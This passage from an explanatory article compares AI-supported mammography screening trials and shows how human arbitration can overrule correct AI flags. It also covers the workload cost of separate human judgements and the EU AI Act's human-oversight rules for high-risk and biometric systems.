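MASAI's lead is smaller than the percentages suggest. Its control group had a low detection rate, so a 29% increase means about 1.4 extra cancers detected per 1,000 women, compared with 1.0 in GEMINI. The studies also used different AI systems in different countries, and none compared separate reading with sorting and marking. They do show that a workflow can succeed without separate judgements.

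Detecting more cancers is useful only if it helps patients, and some of the extra ones might have done no harm before the next screening. Interval cancers, which come to light between screenings after a normal result, are therefore an important check. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 of them per 1,000 women in MASAI's AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The ratio of 0.88 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial therefore met its aim of showing that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse, but it did not show that there were fewer interval cancers. (AuntMinnie's title gets this wrong.)

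Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. But this share rises whenever screening detects more cancers, even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. With 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been about 78%.

### When arbitration discards a correct answer

A tiebreaker can undo much of what a separate AI adds. The London study shows this clearly because it followed the women for 39 months, so it included cancers that nobody found at the original screening. The table shows how many of these cancers the readers or the AI flagged, and how many led to a recall after arbitration.

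| | Interval cancers (136) | Cancers found at the next screening (235) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by either of two human readers | 21 | 30 |
| Recalled after arbitration | 8 | 13 |
| Flagged by a human reader or the AI | 44 | 80 |
| Recalled after arbitration | 12 | 19 |

Before arbitration, replacing a reader with the AI more than doubled the number of interval cancers and next-screening cancers that at least one party had flagged. After arbitration, the advantage was only 4 interval cancers and 6 next-screening cancers. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer, including those whose cancers were found at the original screening.

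The arbitrators had some good reasons to overrule the AI. With the AI as a reader, arbitration spared about 3,900 women without cancer an unnecessary recall, roughly 33 for every cancer it dismissed. Warren and colleagues knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of them, the AI had marked the wrong place, so an arbitrator who looked there and saw nothing suspicious had good grounds to dismiss the mark. In 24 others, the AI had marked only the cancer.

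Those 24 cases are the most worrying for a hospital that hopes AI will find cancers that people miss. If people can't see a cancer even when the AI points to it, a human tiebreaker will usually reject the AI's correct answer. Better explanations might help, as Warren and colleagues suggest. A hospital could also order another test instead of getting another opinion on the same image, or call some of these women back sooner, but it would have to weigh the benefit against the many false alarms.

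Studies that stop before arbitration can therefore make an AI look more useful than it will be. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that replacing one reader with AI increased the cancer detection rate by 18% to 20% before arbitration. Imperial College London says the study covered 115,973 scans from five British screening services and that the AI identified 25% of interval cancers. When people arbitrated the cases in Warren and colleagues' smaller sample, the increase in cancer detection could easily have been due to chance.

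### What separate judgements cost

How much extra human work a confirmation tree requires depends on what it replaces. Per 100 cases, the trees in the ten datasets needed about 34 more human answers and produced 4.45 more correct decisions than one person who receives AI advice. That is seven or eight extra answers for each extra correct decision, which may be justified for cancer cases but excessive for beer reviews.

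In breast screening, separate human and AI readings can save work because two people already read every image, and the AI can replace one of them. Warren and colleagues estimate that using an AI as the second reader would cut total reading time by 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. But the number of arbitrations rose by 53% overall, and by 142% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements. Some services let radiographers do ordinary readings but not arbitrations, so they could save time overall and still run short of staff who can arbitrate. The AI also couldn't process about 9% of the examinations, which would still need two human readers.

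A service can reduce the reading load by letting the AI replace the second reader only when the AI and the first reader agree that no recall is needed. In a GEMINI simulation, this cut reading work by 37% and recalls by 12%, and missed none of the cancers that routine reading had found. However, no second reader checks for cancers that both the first reader and the AI miss, and de Vries and colleagues don't yet have the data on interval cancers that would reveal them.

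### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee them to remain aware of automation bias. It does not require those people to form a judgement before they see the system's output. Awareness may not help much without a change in workflow, since most people in Vicente and Matute's experiments noticed the AI's mistakes and many still followed them.

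The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. A confirmation tree would not satisfy this rule, because one person's agreement with the AI would settle the match. However, EU or national lawmakers can waive the requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although these are some of the areas where a false match can do the most harm.

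The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for biometric identification and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Two separate checks of a face match are not necessarily independent. Software that searches a large database returns the most similar faces, so its false matches will often be lookalikes who fool both checkers, much as an X-ray that is hard to read can mislead both a radiologist and an AI. The checkers also know which face the software chose. An agency could hide the software's choice by showing them several similar faces and asking which one, if any, is the person in the picture, but Article 14 does not require this.
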